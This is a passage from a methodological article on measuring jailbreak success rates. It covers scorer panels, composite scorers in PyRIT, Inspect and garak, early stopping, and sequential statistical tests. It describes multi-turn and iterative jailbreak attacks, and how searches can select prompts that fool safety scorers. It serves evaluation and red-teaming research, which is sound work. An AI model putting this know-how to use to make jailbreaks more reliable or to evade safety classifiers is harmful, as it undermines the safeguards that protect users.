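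In a small manual check, about a fifth of the confirmed responses opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, but most of these went on to provide the harmful material. A human reviewer who read only the openings would have overruled the panel on these responses, and would usually have been wrong.

### Asking one scorer ten times

A tester can also collect several verdicts by running one scorer repeatedly on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a jailbreak prompt as successful only if k verdicts in a row are "harmful". They tested four attacks on five open-weight models, and their scorers were two versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text. Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. One attack's success rate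 fell from 96% to 80%, but the ranking of the attacks did not change.

Randomness in the scorer caused the whole drop. At a scorer temperature of zero, Llama Guard repeated its verdict every time, so ten verdicts gave the same success rate as one. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the rates by 15 to 54 percentage points, with the largest fall from 86% to 32% when ten verdicts had to agree. The paper's introduction describes a higher scorer temperature as inflating the rate, but its results show a fall. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the main text describes a test set of only ten prompts, while the appendix gives 1,000.

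The lower rate isn't necessarily the more accurate one, though Monteuuis and colleagues treat it that way. If a scorer flags a response with probability q on each run, it flags it on all ten runs with probability q^10. A harmful response that the scorer flags 90% of the time would count as a success only 35% of the time. Requiring ten positive verdicts therefore discards real successes as well as false ones, and it keeps any false success that the scorer flags on every run.

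Requiring ten verdicts instead of one during the search also raised success rates under the strict final count, by 12 to 30 points. The search then kept only candidates that the scorer flagged consistently. Some of those may be more harmful, but others may just be better at getting false positives from that scorer, especially when the same model also does the final scoring.

Setting the temperature to zero takes less compute and removes random variation if the tester runs the scorer locally, but it may not be enough for a commercial model. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Claude models at temperature zero. The outputs were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Outputs with different wording may still lead to the same verdict, but a tester should check whether they do.

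### When a panel is worth having

Different models make at least some different mistakes, while a single model run many times at the same setting mostly repeats its own. Apollo Research (2026) found that averaging scores across models and providers consistently beat running one model several times, and that two cheap models often beat one run of an expensive one. It also found that Anthropic's models gave very similar judgements, so a panel of them might add little. However, the reference labels came from a review by several models, which may have favoured panels.

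The best mixture of scorers may include some weaker ones, but adding them helps only if the benefit of less correlated errors outweighs the mistakes they bring. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six frontier models, the effective number of votes on the safety dataset rose from 2.0 to 3.1, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. On the general comparisons, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the 11-model vote was slightly less accurate than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

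A panel sometimes adds almost nothing. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models graded answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Once accuracy was near 89%, majority votes of three improved it by 0.06 percentage points. Kohli's nine-model panel was slightly better than its best member on one dataset and clearly worse on two others, where weaker members with similar errors could outvote the best one. But a tester needs human labels to identify the best member, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice when there are none.

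Changing the scorers' instructions can matter more than adding scorers. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) compared a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 with human labels on 1,100 responses from three datasets. With instructions from an existing benchmark, precision averaged 66.5%, and all three models tended to count a response as harmful if it merely discussed a harmful topic. New instructions, which asked whether the response actually enabled harm, raised precision to 91.3% and lowered the true positive rate only from 90.6% to 86.0%.

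Even then, the majority vote had a false positive rate of about 3.6% on two of the datasets and 11% on the third, calculated from the published accuracy figures. As with the validation sets described earlier, the rate may be lower in a typical jailbreak run, but using the majority vote of three scorers from different companies doesn't guarantee the 0.03% in the worked example.

Small changes in the wording of a scorer's instructions can also change its verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote safety policies without changing their meaning and asked models to apply them to records of AI agents' actions. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the scorers' normal variation, though the most capable scorer they tested varied no more than usual. Giving every scorer on a panel the same instructions may therefore add a shared source of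 error, but giving each a different criterion would make their agreement hard to interpret.

The earlier advice to validate the whole scoring procedure therefore applies to panels too. Multiplying the members' separate error rates assumes that their errors are independent, and these studies found that they are not.

The any-scorer rule is still useful for choosing which responses people read. In the 100-request example, people would read about 148 responses flagged by either of two scorers, compared with 95 flagged by one. After they discard the false positives, ASR@50 would be 18.4% with two scorers and 18.0% with one. The true value is 18.5%. Used this way, the second scorer helps find real successes, and its false positives only add reading time.

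### Composite scorers in red-teaming tools

Popular open-source tools make these rules easy to apply. In PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, a composite scorer combines true-or-false scorers with AND (all must return true), OR (one is enough) or MAJORITY. Microsoft's *Combining & Stacking Scorers* also shows how to use a cutoff to turn a rating into a verdict, or reverse a verdict so that "did not refuse" counts as a success. A tester can feed any of these scorers into another composite, so the final rule may have several layers.

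PyRIT users have to choose the rule for combining several scorers' verdicts, since Microsoft's reference entry for the composite scorer, *pyrit.score.TrueFalseCompositeScorer*, lists no default. PyRIT does have a default OR elsewhere, but it combines one scorer's verdicts on the pieces of a single response, according to Microsoft's *pyrit.score.TrueFalseScorer*. If researchers reported only that they "used PyRIT's default scoring", readers would not know how they had combined several scorers.

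The choice also affects the attack. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, a "True" score ends the attack immediately, as Song (2026) explains in *Scoring Scorers*. With an OR composite, one scorer's mistaken "True" is enough to end it. Microsoft now tests PyRIT's scorers against several hundred human-labelled responses and stores the results for each configuration, including the model, instructions and temperature. Users can run the same test on their own scorers. A composite is itself a scorer, so they can measure its error rates this way, although a few hundred responses are far too few to confirm an FPR of 0.05%.

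Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can combine scores by "mode", which takes the most frequent score, or by "majority", which requires more than half the votes. The two can differ when there are more than two possible grades. If four scorers return two successes, one partial success and one failure, "mode" gives a success with only half the votes. A third option, "collect", keeps every scorer's result. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes how to calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, from those results. Alpha cannot detect a mistake that all the scorers share.

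Inspect can also run scorers in a cascade, starting with the cheapest and stopping at the first one that gives a full score. If a full score means a successful jailbreak, this is the any-scorer rule, but it can run fewer scorers. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* warns that the early scorers should not be prone to false positives, because the later ones don't run after a full score and so can't correct it. The refusal-phrase lists described earlier would be a particularly bad first stage.

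The vulnerability scanner garak keeps the verdicts separate. It prints one row of results for each detector (garak's term for a scorer), as its introductory guide shows. By default, a detector score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit, according to garak's *Scan evaluation*. The separate rows make disagreements between detectors visible, but a user who quotes only the row with the highest failure rate has chosen the scorer after seeing the results. Garak also publishes accuracy figures for its detectors, based on labels that come partly from people and partly from groups of language models, as garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains. Where the labels come from models, a detector can appear accurate by making the same mistakes as those models.

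## Stopping at the first success or sampling on

Many testing tools stop working on a request as soon as the scorer flags a response as a success. This saves money and doesn't change ASR@N under the usual counting rule, because later attempts can't undo a success. In the 100-request example, the reported ASR@50 is 50.4% whether the tester stops at the first flagged response or makes all 50 attempts on every request.

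The two rates match only if the same scorer stops the attempts and produces the final result, every request keeps the same budget, and stopping on one request doesn't alter the attempts on another. A tester can easily break the budget condition by accident. In the example, stopping reduces the number of attempts from 5,000 to about 3,505. If the tester uses the saved attempts on requests that the scorer hasn't flagged yet, each of those can have up to about 86 attempts, and the reported rate rises to 66%. The test still uses 5,000 attempts in total, but the result is ASR@86. More than half of the saved attempts come from unbreakable requests on which a false positive ended the testing, so a scorer with more false positives reduces the number of attempts further.

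Attacks that learn from earlier requests can break the last condition. *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy*, from the open-source testing tool promptfoo, describes an attack called Hydra that shares successful tactics across a whole scan. How long such an attack kept going on earlier requests may affect what it tries on later ones.

### Success rates per attempt

A stopped run shows how many attempts each request needed, and testers sometimes turn that number into a success rate. If the first success came on attempt T, the obvious estimate of the chance of success per attempt is 1/T. This estimate is much too high on average. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success comes on attempt t with probability p(1 − p)^(t−1). Weighting 1/t by these probabilities and adding them up gives

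average of 1/T = −p × ln(p) ÷ (1 − p)

For p = 5%, the average estimate is 15.8%. One request in twenty succeeds on its first attempt and gets an estimate of 100%. Those requests alone bring the average to the correct 5%, and all the others raise it further. The exaggeration is worse for weaker attacks. At p = 1% the average estimate is 4.7 times the true rate, and at p = 0.1% it is 6.9 times.

Hughes and colleagues used 1/T for each broken request to try to improve their forecasts for large budgets. For text requests, the new method cut the forecast error from 5.0 to 3.3 percentage points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For requests presented as images, however, it overestimated the final rate by 32 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues blame the probabilities they assumed for requests that the attack never broke, but they did not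 test the effect of 1/T separately.

Dividing total successes by total attempts is better if the requests are about equally hard. With a perfect scorer, the 20 breakable requests in the example produce about 18.5 first successes in 369 attempts, which gives the correct rate of 5%. The 80 unbreakable requests add 4,000 attempts and no successes, which lowers the ratio to 0.42%, but the true average across all 100 requests is 1%. The ratio is too low because stopping at the first success leaves easy requests with fewer attempts than hard ones, which use the whole budget. Making all 50 attempts on every request would correct it.

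To stop early and still estimate p for each request, a tester can wait for more than one success. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1945 that if sampling ends at the r-th success, on attempt T, an unbiased estimate is

(r − 1) ÷ (T − 1)

The stopping rule guarantees that the last attempt is a success, so the estimator leaves it out. If the third success comes on attempt 41, the estimate is 2/40, or 5%, while the simple ratio 3/41 gives 7.3%. If a request reaches the limit of N attempts with k successes, where k < r, the estimate is k/N, and the method remains unbiased. The average over all requests is therefore an unbiased estimate of ASR@1, even when some requests are much harder than others. With r = 2, the estimates for single requests are very noisy, and the method fails for attacks that improve over successive attempts.

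When sampling stops at the first success (r = 1), Haldane's formula gives zero for every T above 1. The only unbiased estimate of a request's success rate is then 100% if the first attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise. Averaging these estimates over the requests gives the share that succeeded on the first attempt, which is ASR@1.

A stopped run can also supply success rates for smaller budgets, if the tester keeps the attempts in order. ASR@10 is the share of requests whose first success came by the tenth attempt. Drawing ten stored attempts at random works on complete records but overestimates ASR@10 on stopped runs. If a request's only recorded success was on attempt 40, ten random draws include it a quarter of the time, even though the first ten attempts all failed. For requests with p = 5%, random draws would on average give an ASR@10 of 67%, when the true value is 40%.

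Hughes and colleagues describe drawing attempts at random, without replacement, from runs that ended at the first success. Their success rates for budgets below the maximum are therefore probably too high. The same error would make the fitted growth curves too flat, which may be one reason so many of their forecasts were too low.

### Checking the successes afterwards

Suppose the tester in the example stops sampling each request at the first positive (a response the scorer flags as a success), and a careful expert then reads those responses. About 50.4 of the 100 requests have a positive. Of these, 31.6 are unbreakable, so their positives are all false. The other 18.8 are breakable, and their first positives are real 83% of the time (4.5% ÷ 5.45%). The expert therefore confirms 15.5 of the 50.4 responses, a precision of 31%.

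Within 50 attempts, 18.5 requests would have had a real success, so the raw rate of 50.4% is far too high and the checked rate of 15.5% is too low. On about 2.5 requests, a false positive ended testing before a real success that the scorer would have caught. On another 0.5, the scorer would have missed every real success even with the full budget. Reading every response generated before testing stopped, flagged or not, raises the checked rate only to 16.0%, because most of the missing successes were never generated.

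The 31% precision is lower than the 47.6% given earlier for the full 5,000 responses because stopping keeps at most one positive per request. Over a full run, a breakable request gets 2.7 positives on average and an unbreakable one gets 0.5, so stopping removes many of the real positives and few of the false ones. Precision measured on complete runs therefore shouldn't be used to correct stopped ones. Even the right precision gives 50.4% × 31%, or 15.5% again.

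Hughes and colleagues similarly found that the success rate on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off at large budgets, which they attribute to their own hand review. The attack stopped when a response was flagged, and if a reviewer then rejected that response, the request counted as a failure even though much of the budget was unused. They warn that the plateau wrongly suggests a limit to the attack's performance and propose resuming the attack from where it stopped.

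Their search already included filters meant to prevent false stops. It ignored a positive if the response had 50 words or fewer, differed from the request by no more than eight words, or contained phrases typical of a model trying to decipher the scrambled text. Simple filters like these help, but anything they wrongly reject is lost unless a person checks the rejected responses.

Nguyen and colleagues note in their discussion of budgets that using a scorer to stop the attempts affects which responses a later scorer assesses. This can also distort comparisons between attacks. If two equally strong attacks use different search scorers, the one whose scorer has more false positives will stop early more often and look weaker once its responses are checked.

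### Whether the same prompt works again

A search that stops at the first success also doesn't measure how reliably the successful prompt works. In the 100-request example, a prompt that succeeded once will fail 95% of the time when resent, because every attempt on a breakable request has the same 5% chance of success.

If some prompts for a request are better than others, the search tends to find the better ones. Let p now be the success probability of a randomly chosen prompt. The expected success rate on resending a prompt that has worked once is

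(average of p²) ÷ (average of p)

In the earlier case where only half of the prompt variants ever work, a variant that has already succeeded will succeed again 10% of the time, compared with 5% for an untried one.

Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt another 100 times. At temperature 1, they got harmful responses about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The text figures ranged from 14.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature zero, most text prompts worked either almost every time or almost never. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may be quite different for current models.

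Their conclusion that the attack exploits randomness and does not find reliable patterns is only partly right, because a successful prompt still worked much more often than a new one. Nearly half of the requests broken on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 100 attempts, so new variants of those requests rarely worked.

Whether reliability matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one set of instructions needs only one harmful response, so ASR@N is the relevant measure. A prompt posted online for others to use is more dangerous if it works most of the time. A tester can measure this with little extra work by resending each successful prompt 20 times and reporting the average beside the ASR. The tester still has to check the original response, because a real success can easily be followed by 20 refusals.

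### Alternatives to stopping at the first positive

The tester can make all N attempts, continue until a second positive, or have a person check each positive immediately and continue only if it is false. The table shows the average results in the 100-request example, assuming that human checkers make no mistakes and that the second scorer has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently.

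| Procedure | Attempts used | Responses people read | ASR@50 (true: 18.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first positive and count it | 3,505 | 0 | 50.4% |
| Stop at the first positive, then a person checks it | 3,505 | 50 | 15.5% |
| Stop at the second positive and count only requests that reach it | 4,501 | 0 | 22.4% |
| Stop at the second positive, then a person checks all positives | 4,501 | 73 | 17.7% |
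| A second scorer checks each positive; continue unless it agrees | 4,421 | 0 | 17.9% |
| A person checks each positive; continue unless it is real | 4,400 | 62 | 18.0% |
| Make all 50 attempts, then a person checks every positive | 5,000 | 95 | 18.0% |

Immediate human checks give the same rate as the full run with about a third less reading, but the attack has to wait for the reader. The full run is simpler and leaves a record that others can rescore with a different scorer or criterion. The automatic second check takes almost the same number of attempts as the human one and needs only about 63 calls to the second scorer. However, its 17.9% figure assumes that the two scorers make independent errors, and language models often make the same mistakes.

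Requiring two positives gives a reported rate of 22.4%, which is close to the true rate mainly because two errors offset each other. The rule counts 7.2 unbreakable requests as successes and misses 4.7 of the 20 breakable ones. Requiring three positives lowers the reported rate to 11.5%. Even with a perfect scorer, the two-positive rule would report too low a rate, 14.4%, because some requests succeed only once in 50 attempts.

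The number of positives to require also depends on the budget. With 200 attempts per request, most unbreakable requests get at least two false positives, and the two-positive rule gives a success rate of 68%. Extra positives are more useful as responses to check than as a requirement for success. As the table shows, reading up to two positives per request finds nearly all the real successes that reading every positive would find.

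### How many positives are enough

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several positives per request instead of stopping at the first. For each attack, it plots the chance that at least one of a given number of positives is a real success. The number needed varies by attack and target model.

A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. If each positive is real with probability v, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of r positives is real is

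1 − (1 − v)^r

People confirmed 22% of positives across all the attacks in the audit. At that precision, and if positives were independent, it would take 13 of them to be 95% confident of at least one real success. The audit's overall precision may not apply to any particular attack, and the independence assumption is even more doubtful.

False positives tend to cluster by request, so collecting more positives on the same request can repeat the same scoring mistake. In the 100-request example, if errors are independent, only 1.1 of the 80 unbreakable requests get three or more positives on average. If the scorer's false positives all fall on a tenth of the requests, as in the earlier variation, 7.1 unbreakable requests get at least three positives, and 4.6 get at least five.

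The audit found that scorer accuracy varied considerably between requests. On the 41 of 100 requests where the scorers did best, average accuracy was 70%, compared with 57% overall. The improvement would be somewhat smaller on new responses, because the researchers selected those requests by their measured accuracy. Dropping the other 59 would also change which requests the success rate covers, and the kinds of harm that are hard to judge may be the ones that matter most.

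A tester should therefore have people read at least one positive from every request that would count as a success, and more if the first is a false positive.

### Default settings in open-source tools

Popular tools differ in when they stop, and a user who keeps the default settings may not notice.

| Tool and type of attack | Default limit | Stops at a success? |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, single prompt | 1 attempt, no retries | Yes, when the user allows retries |
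| PyRIT, red-teaming conversation | 10 turns | Yes |
| PyRIT, fixed series of prompts | The whole series | No |
| garak, ordinary probe | 5 responses per prompt | No |
| garak, iterative probe | 10 calls per conversation | Depends on the probe |
| garak, GOAT conversation | 5 calls | Yes |
| promptfoo, Crescendo and GOAT conversations | A set number of turns | Yes |
| promptfoo, single-turn iterative attack | A token budget | Yes |

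Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.PromptSendingAttack* gives the default number of retries as zero, so someone who sends single prompts in PyRIT without changing the settings measures ASR@1. Setting the number of retries to 49 would give a budget of 50 attempts. According to Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.single_turn.prompt_sending*, the result of an attack contains the last response and its score, but only references to the earlier failed conversations. Anyone who plans to rescore the attempts will need to save those conversations too.

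PyRIT's red-teaming attack uses the score on each response to write the next prompt, and Microsoft limits it to ten turns. Another PyRIT attack sends a fixed series of prompts, always runs to the end and, as Microsoft describes it, scores only the final response. If the model gives harmful help halfway through and then refuses, the attack counts as a failure, though early stopping would have counted it as a success.

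The scanner garak normally runs every prompt it has planned. Its documentation on faster runs says users can request fewer than five responses per prompt but recommends at least two, because a single response can miss behaviour that appears only occasionally. According to garak's introduction, the results show how many responses were acceptable out of the total, so the failure rate is a share of responses, not an ASR@5.

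garak's iterative probes, which use each response to write the next prompt, are harder to interpret. A probe may stop when the detector reports a success, when the probe's own check does, or after ten calls, according to garak's reference page. The detector scores every turn unless the probe marks some to skip. One conversation might therefore contribute a single successful response and another ten failures, which is the same imbalance that lowered the pooled rate from 1% to 0.42% earlier.

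GOAT is an attack in which one model plans a conversation with another. In garak's version, an internal judge decides when to stop unless the user changes the default, and garak lists the primary detector as the alternative. If the judge stops at a response that the detector later scores as a failure, the conversation counts as a failure even though the attack had turns left. Using the detector both to stop and to score avoids this mismatch, but the detector's false positives still count as successes.

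Promptfoo stops its Crescendo and GOAT conversations at the first success unless the user turns on "continueAfterSuccess". With this option on, the tool also records later successes but still bases its verdict on the first flagged turn. The extra turns can't change the reported rate, but a person can use them to check whether a conversation whose first flagged success was false later produced a real one. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* lists a token budget as the limit for the single-turn iterative attacks. Requests with long prompts or responses may get fewer attempts than others, so the result doesn't correspond to ASR@N for any single N.

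Strands Agents, a framework for building AI agents, uses a separate evaluator to rescore the full record of every attack. This can remove false successes, but the evaluator has nothing to score after an attack stops. Nguyen and colleagues recommend saving the score that caused each stop, along with every prompt and response in order, so that a later checker can find the requests that ended on a false positive and resume testing them with their remaining budget.

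## Deciding when the whole study stops

Stopping a whole study early can distort its result, even though stopping early on a single request doesn't necessarily change ASR@N. The success rate across requests can rise or fall as results come in, so a team that chooses when to stop can stop when the rate is high.

Suppose a team compares its attack with a rival attack on 50 requests and finds a lead that isn't statistically significant. It adds 25 requests and tests again, then adds 25 more. Another team reruns its test of a defence with new random seeds until the defence looks broken. Even with matched budgets and a perfect scorer, both teams will too often report differences that don't exist.

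People who do this often don't see it as cheating. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a famous psychology experiment on "power posing" whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion. The team ran about 25 subjects, then 10 more, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way, which seemed at the time like a way to save money. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. Jailbreak testers who pay for each response also have a financial reason to check their results as they go.

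### How repeated looks create false findings

By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%. If two attacks are equally strong, a single test at a sample size fixed in advance will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If the team instead tests repeatedly as data come in and stops at the first significant result, the false positive rate rises above 5%, because each test is another chance to find a difference by luck.

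Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that five equally spaced looks raise a nominal 5% false positive rate to about 14%, and ten looks raise it to 19%. The table shows a longer series from Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978), along with the stricter significance level each look would need to keep the overall rate at 5%.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false "significant" result | Level needed at each look |
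|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | not given |
| 1,000 | 53% | not given |
| Unlimited | 100% | none is strict enough |

Five unrelated tests would produce at least one false finding 23% of the time, and ten would do so 40% of the time. Repeated looks produce false findings less often because each look reuses all the earlier data, so consecutive results are usually similar.

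*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that peeking and then collecting more data after a disappointing result also raises the chance of detecting a real difference. The team's mistake is to still report its error rate as 5%.

The last row of the table holds because a study that never ends contains infinitely many nearly fresh tests, and sooner or later one of them comes out significant by chance. Each time the study grows a hundredfold, the earlier requests make up only 1% of the data, so the next test has almost a fresh 5% chance of a false finding. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how fast this happens. As the number of requests n grows, chance alone will repeatedly bring the lead, measured in standard errors, back to about √(2 ln ln n). That expression passes 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, at around 900 requests, but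 passes 3 only at around 10³⁹. A stricter fixed threshold therefore gives excellent protection in practice for a long time, although the lead will eventually cross any fixed threshold by chance if the study never stops.

### Doob's theorem on fair games

According to a famous theorem, no rule for when to quit changes a player's expected winnings in a fair game, which seems to contradict all this.

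Let M_t be a player's winnings after t rounds. The game is fair if, whatever has happened so far, the expected winnings after the next round equal the current winnings:

E[M_t | the first t − 1 rounds] = M_(t−1)

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. A stopping time τ is the round at which the player quits, under any rule that uses only the rounds already played. Joseph Doob's optional stopping theorem is

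E[M_τ] = E[M_0]

and it holds if at least one of these conditions is true:

- The player always quits by some fixed round.
- The player is certain to quit eventually, and the winnings stay within fixed limits until then.
- The expected number of rounds is finite, and no single round can change the winnings by more than a fixed amount.

Suppose a player bets $1 on each toss of a fair coin and quits when $1 ahead or after 100 tosses. The player finishes $1 ahead in 92% of games. In the other 8%, the average loss is $11.56, so the expected winnings are exactly zero, as the theorem requires. Without the limit of 100 tosses, the player is certain to finish $1 ahead. The theorem no longer applies because none of its conditions holds: the game can go on indefinitely, the losses along the way have no limit, and the expected number of tosses is infinite.

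The tosses can stand for requests on which exactly one of two equally strong attacks succeeds. A team that publishes as soon as its attack is one request ahead will get to publish within 100 such requests 92% of the time. Its average lead over many studies is still zero, but readers see the 92% and not the studies in which its attack fell far behind. The theorem applies to the average lead, while a p-value depends on how often the lead crosses a threshold. Requiring a significant lead makes a crossing rarer, but a team that keeps checking can still end up with many small wins, offset by a few large deficits.

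### Ville's inequality and a test built from it

A player who cannot go into debt can't make that exchange. Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and never stakes more than is in hand. Let q be the chance that this bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α, and let the bettor quit at that moment. The average final wealth is then at least q × 1/α, since the wealth in all other cases is zero or more. For wealth that cannot be negative, the expected value at any stopping time is at most the starting $1, even without Doob's conditions. So q/α ≤ 1, and therefore

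P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. With α = 5%, a bettor who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, no matter when or why the game ends.

To turn this into a statistical test, we bet against the claim we doubt, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. If our wealth reaches 20, either the claim is false or an event with at most a 5% chance has happened. Statisticians call the final wealth an e-value and the running total an e-process.

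Suppose a team wants to show that an attack's success rate exceeds 5%. It draws a request at random, runs the attack with its full budget, and records x = 1 for a success or x = 0 for a failure. It then multiplies its wealth by

1 + L(x − 0.05)

where L sets the size of the bet. With L = 5, a success multiplies wealth by 5.75 and a failure by 0.75. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75, which is exactly 1, so the game is fair. If the true rate is lower, the team loses money on average. L can be anything from 0 to 20, since a larger value would put the bettor into debt after a failure.

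Two successes and one failure give 5.75 × 5.75 × 0.75 = 24.8, which is above the threshold of 20. So three requests can be enough to conclude that the rate exceeds 5%, but they give almost no information about how far above 5% it is.

The choice of L affects how soon the test detects a real excess, but not the error guarantee. With L = 5, wealth grows in the long run only if the true success rate is above 14.1%, so the test could easily miss a true rate of 10%. If the true rate is p, wealth grows fastest with L = (p − 0.05) ÷ 0.0475. For an attack with a true success rate of 18.5%, like the one in the 100-request example, the best L is 2.84. The bettor then reaches $20 after about 30 requests on average, compared with about 40 for L = 5.

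The team doesn't know p in advance, but it can adjust L as results arrive, as long as it sets each bet before seeing its outcome. It can also split its dollar among several values of L and add up the proceeds.

The same method works for comparing two attacks. The team ignores requests on which both attacks succeed or both fail, and bets on which attack wins each remaining request. If the attacks are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning. A cautious bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 for a win and 0.5 for a loss. Of the two splits discussed earlier, 8 to 0 brings wealth to 25.6, which passes the threshold, while 18 to 10 brings it to only 1.4.

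Each bet should cover a whole request. Fifty attempts on one request share that request's difficulty, so treating them as fifty independent draws would invalidate the guarantee. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI models read price charts, similarly bets on independent blocks of results. It uses e-values because paid test runs often end early, for instance when the budget runs out or the provider withdraws the model.

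### Fixed samples, planned looks and confidence sequences

The table compares ways of showing that a rate exceeds 5% when the true rate is 18.5%. Each has at most a 5% chance of a false claim. The figures assume a perfect scorer and requests drawn at random from a large pool.

| Design | Average number of requests | Chance of detecting the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Test 40 requests and require 5 successes | 40 | 89% |
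| The same, but end at the fifth success | 26 | 89% |
| Bet with L = 2.84 and end at 40 requests | 23 | 76% |
| Bet with L = 2.84 and no limit | 30 | 100% |

In the second row, stopping early does no harm because the remaining requests cannot change the verdict after the fifth success. This design is better than the bet for a team certain it will test at most 40 requests. But if those requests yield only four successes, the team has to accept the result, because adding ten more and checking again would raise the error rate. With the bet, the team could add ten requests, or a hundred, and continue from its current wealth.

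Group-sequential designs, common in medicine, fall between fixing the sample size in advance and testing by betting. The researchers plan the number and timing of their looks at the data and use a stricter significance level at each look than a single test would use. Pocock illustrated the method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed five times. At the last look, tumours had responded in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 4%, which would be significant in a single test but is above the 1.58% threshold for five looks.

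Another standard design, by O'Brien and Fleming, is very strict at early looks and sets a significance threshold of 4.1% at the last of five looks. The lymphoma result would have narrowly passed it. Both designs keep the overall error rate at 5%, but only if the researchers choose one before they see the data. Pocock's design makes early stopping easier, but its maximum sample is about a fifth larger than a single test needs, compared with about 3% larger for O'Brien and Fleming's.

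In *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, Brannath and Fischer (2026) prove that flexible clinical trial designs and sequential e-value tests are formally equivalent. Trial designers usually try to use the whole permitted error rate, which makes real effects easier to detect, while e-value tests typically leave some of it unused so that testing can continue later. In a simulation with 100 looks from *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), repeated testing at 5% gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for an e-value procedure.

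Readers usually want a range for the success rate as well as a verdict. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct one by imagining a bettor for every possible success rate, who starts with $1 and bets against that rate. The 95% range at any moment consists of all the rates whose bettors have not yet reached $20. The ranges computed after each request form a confidence sequence, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate.

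This protection makes the range wider. If an attack breaks 18 of 100 requests, an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 11.0% to 26.9%. A simple confidence sequence, in which each bettor spreads the dollar evenly over all alternative rates, runs from 7.9% to 32.5%. After two successes in three requests, the confidence sequence runs from 6.7% to 99.6%. Calculating it repeatedly takes a little extra computation, but according to *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), the savings in samples and evaluation time often outweigh that.

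### Errors that a valid stopping rule doesn't fix

All these methods treat the scorer's label as the outcome. In the 100-request example, an attack that never works would have an ASR@50 of 39.5% from the scorer's false positives alone. A bettor using L = 5 would then reach $20 after about seven requests on average and announce that the success rate exceeds 5%. That would be true of the rate of scored successes, even though the attack produced no harmful responses. Testing more requests would only increase the bettor's wealth, so the team has to check or correct the labels before betting on them.

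The guarantee also depends on drawing requests at random. If the team adds more phishing requests after early ones succeed, the bettor may get rich because phishing emails are easy to elicit, even though the success rate over the whole list is below 5%. Choosing requests based on earlier results is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it changes what the test measures.

A team also cannot run ten bets on ten attacks and report only the one with the most wealth. The average wealth of the ten is still a valid e-value, but the maximum is not, because it is selected after seeing the results. The team should therefore choose its analysis in advance.

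### Auditing where a model looks weak

A team that wants to concentrate on weak spots can make a claim about those weak spots rather than about average performance. The method in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the system falls below a target on any sizeable group of inputs. An auditor may choose the next group after seeing all earlier results, but must then draw a case at random from that group.

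The audit tests two opposing hypotheses at once. The "model's null" is that every group making up at least a given share of inputs meets the target. The auditor bets against this on every case. For example, with a target of 85% and a suspected rate of 75%, a correct answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.75 ÷ 0.85, or 0.88, and a wrong one by 0.25 ÷ 0.15, or 1.67. If the model's null is true, no choice of groups makes this bet profitable on average. Reaching $20 therefore shows that a weak group exists.

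The "auditor's null" is the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will settle on failing groups within a budget of m cases. A second bettor bets against this hypothesis, and the system passes the audit if that bettor reaches $20. The second bettor can start only at case m. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test can detect a pass more often than its false alarm rate, because a strategy that has found nothing might still find something by case m. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so the audit doesn't need a stricter threshold for testing both.

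Early bets are often wasted while the auditor is still looking for the weak group. The best-performing version of the method therefore divides its money among many possible starting points and uses earlier results to estimate how low the suspected group's accuracy might be.

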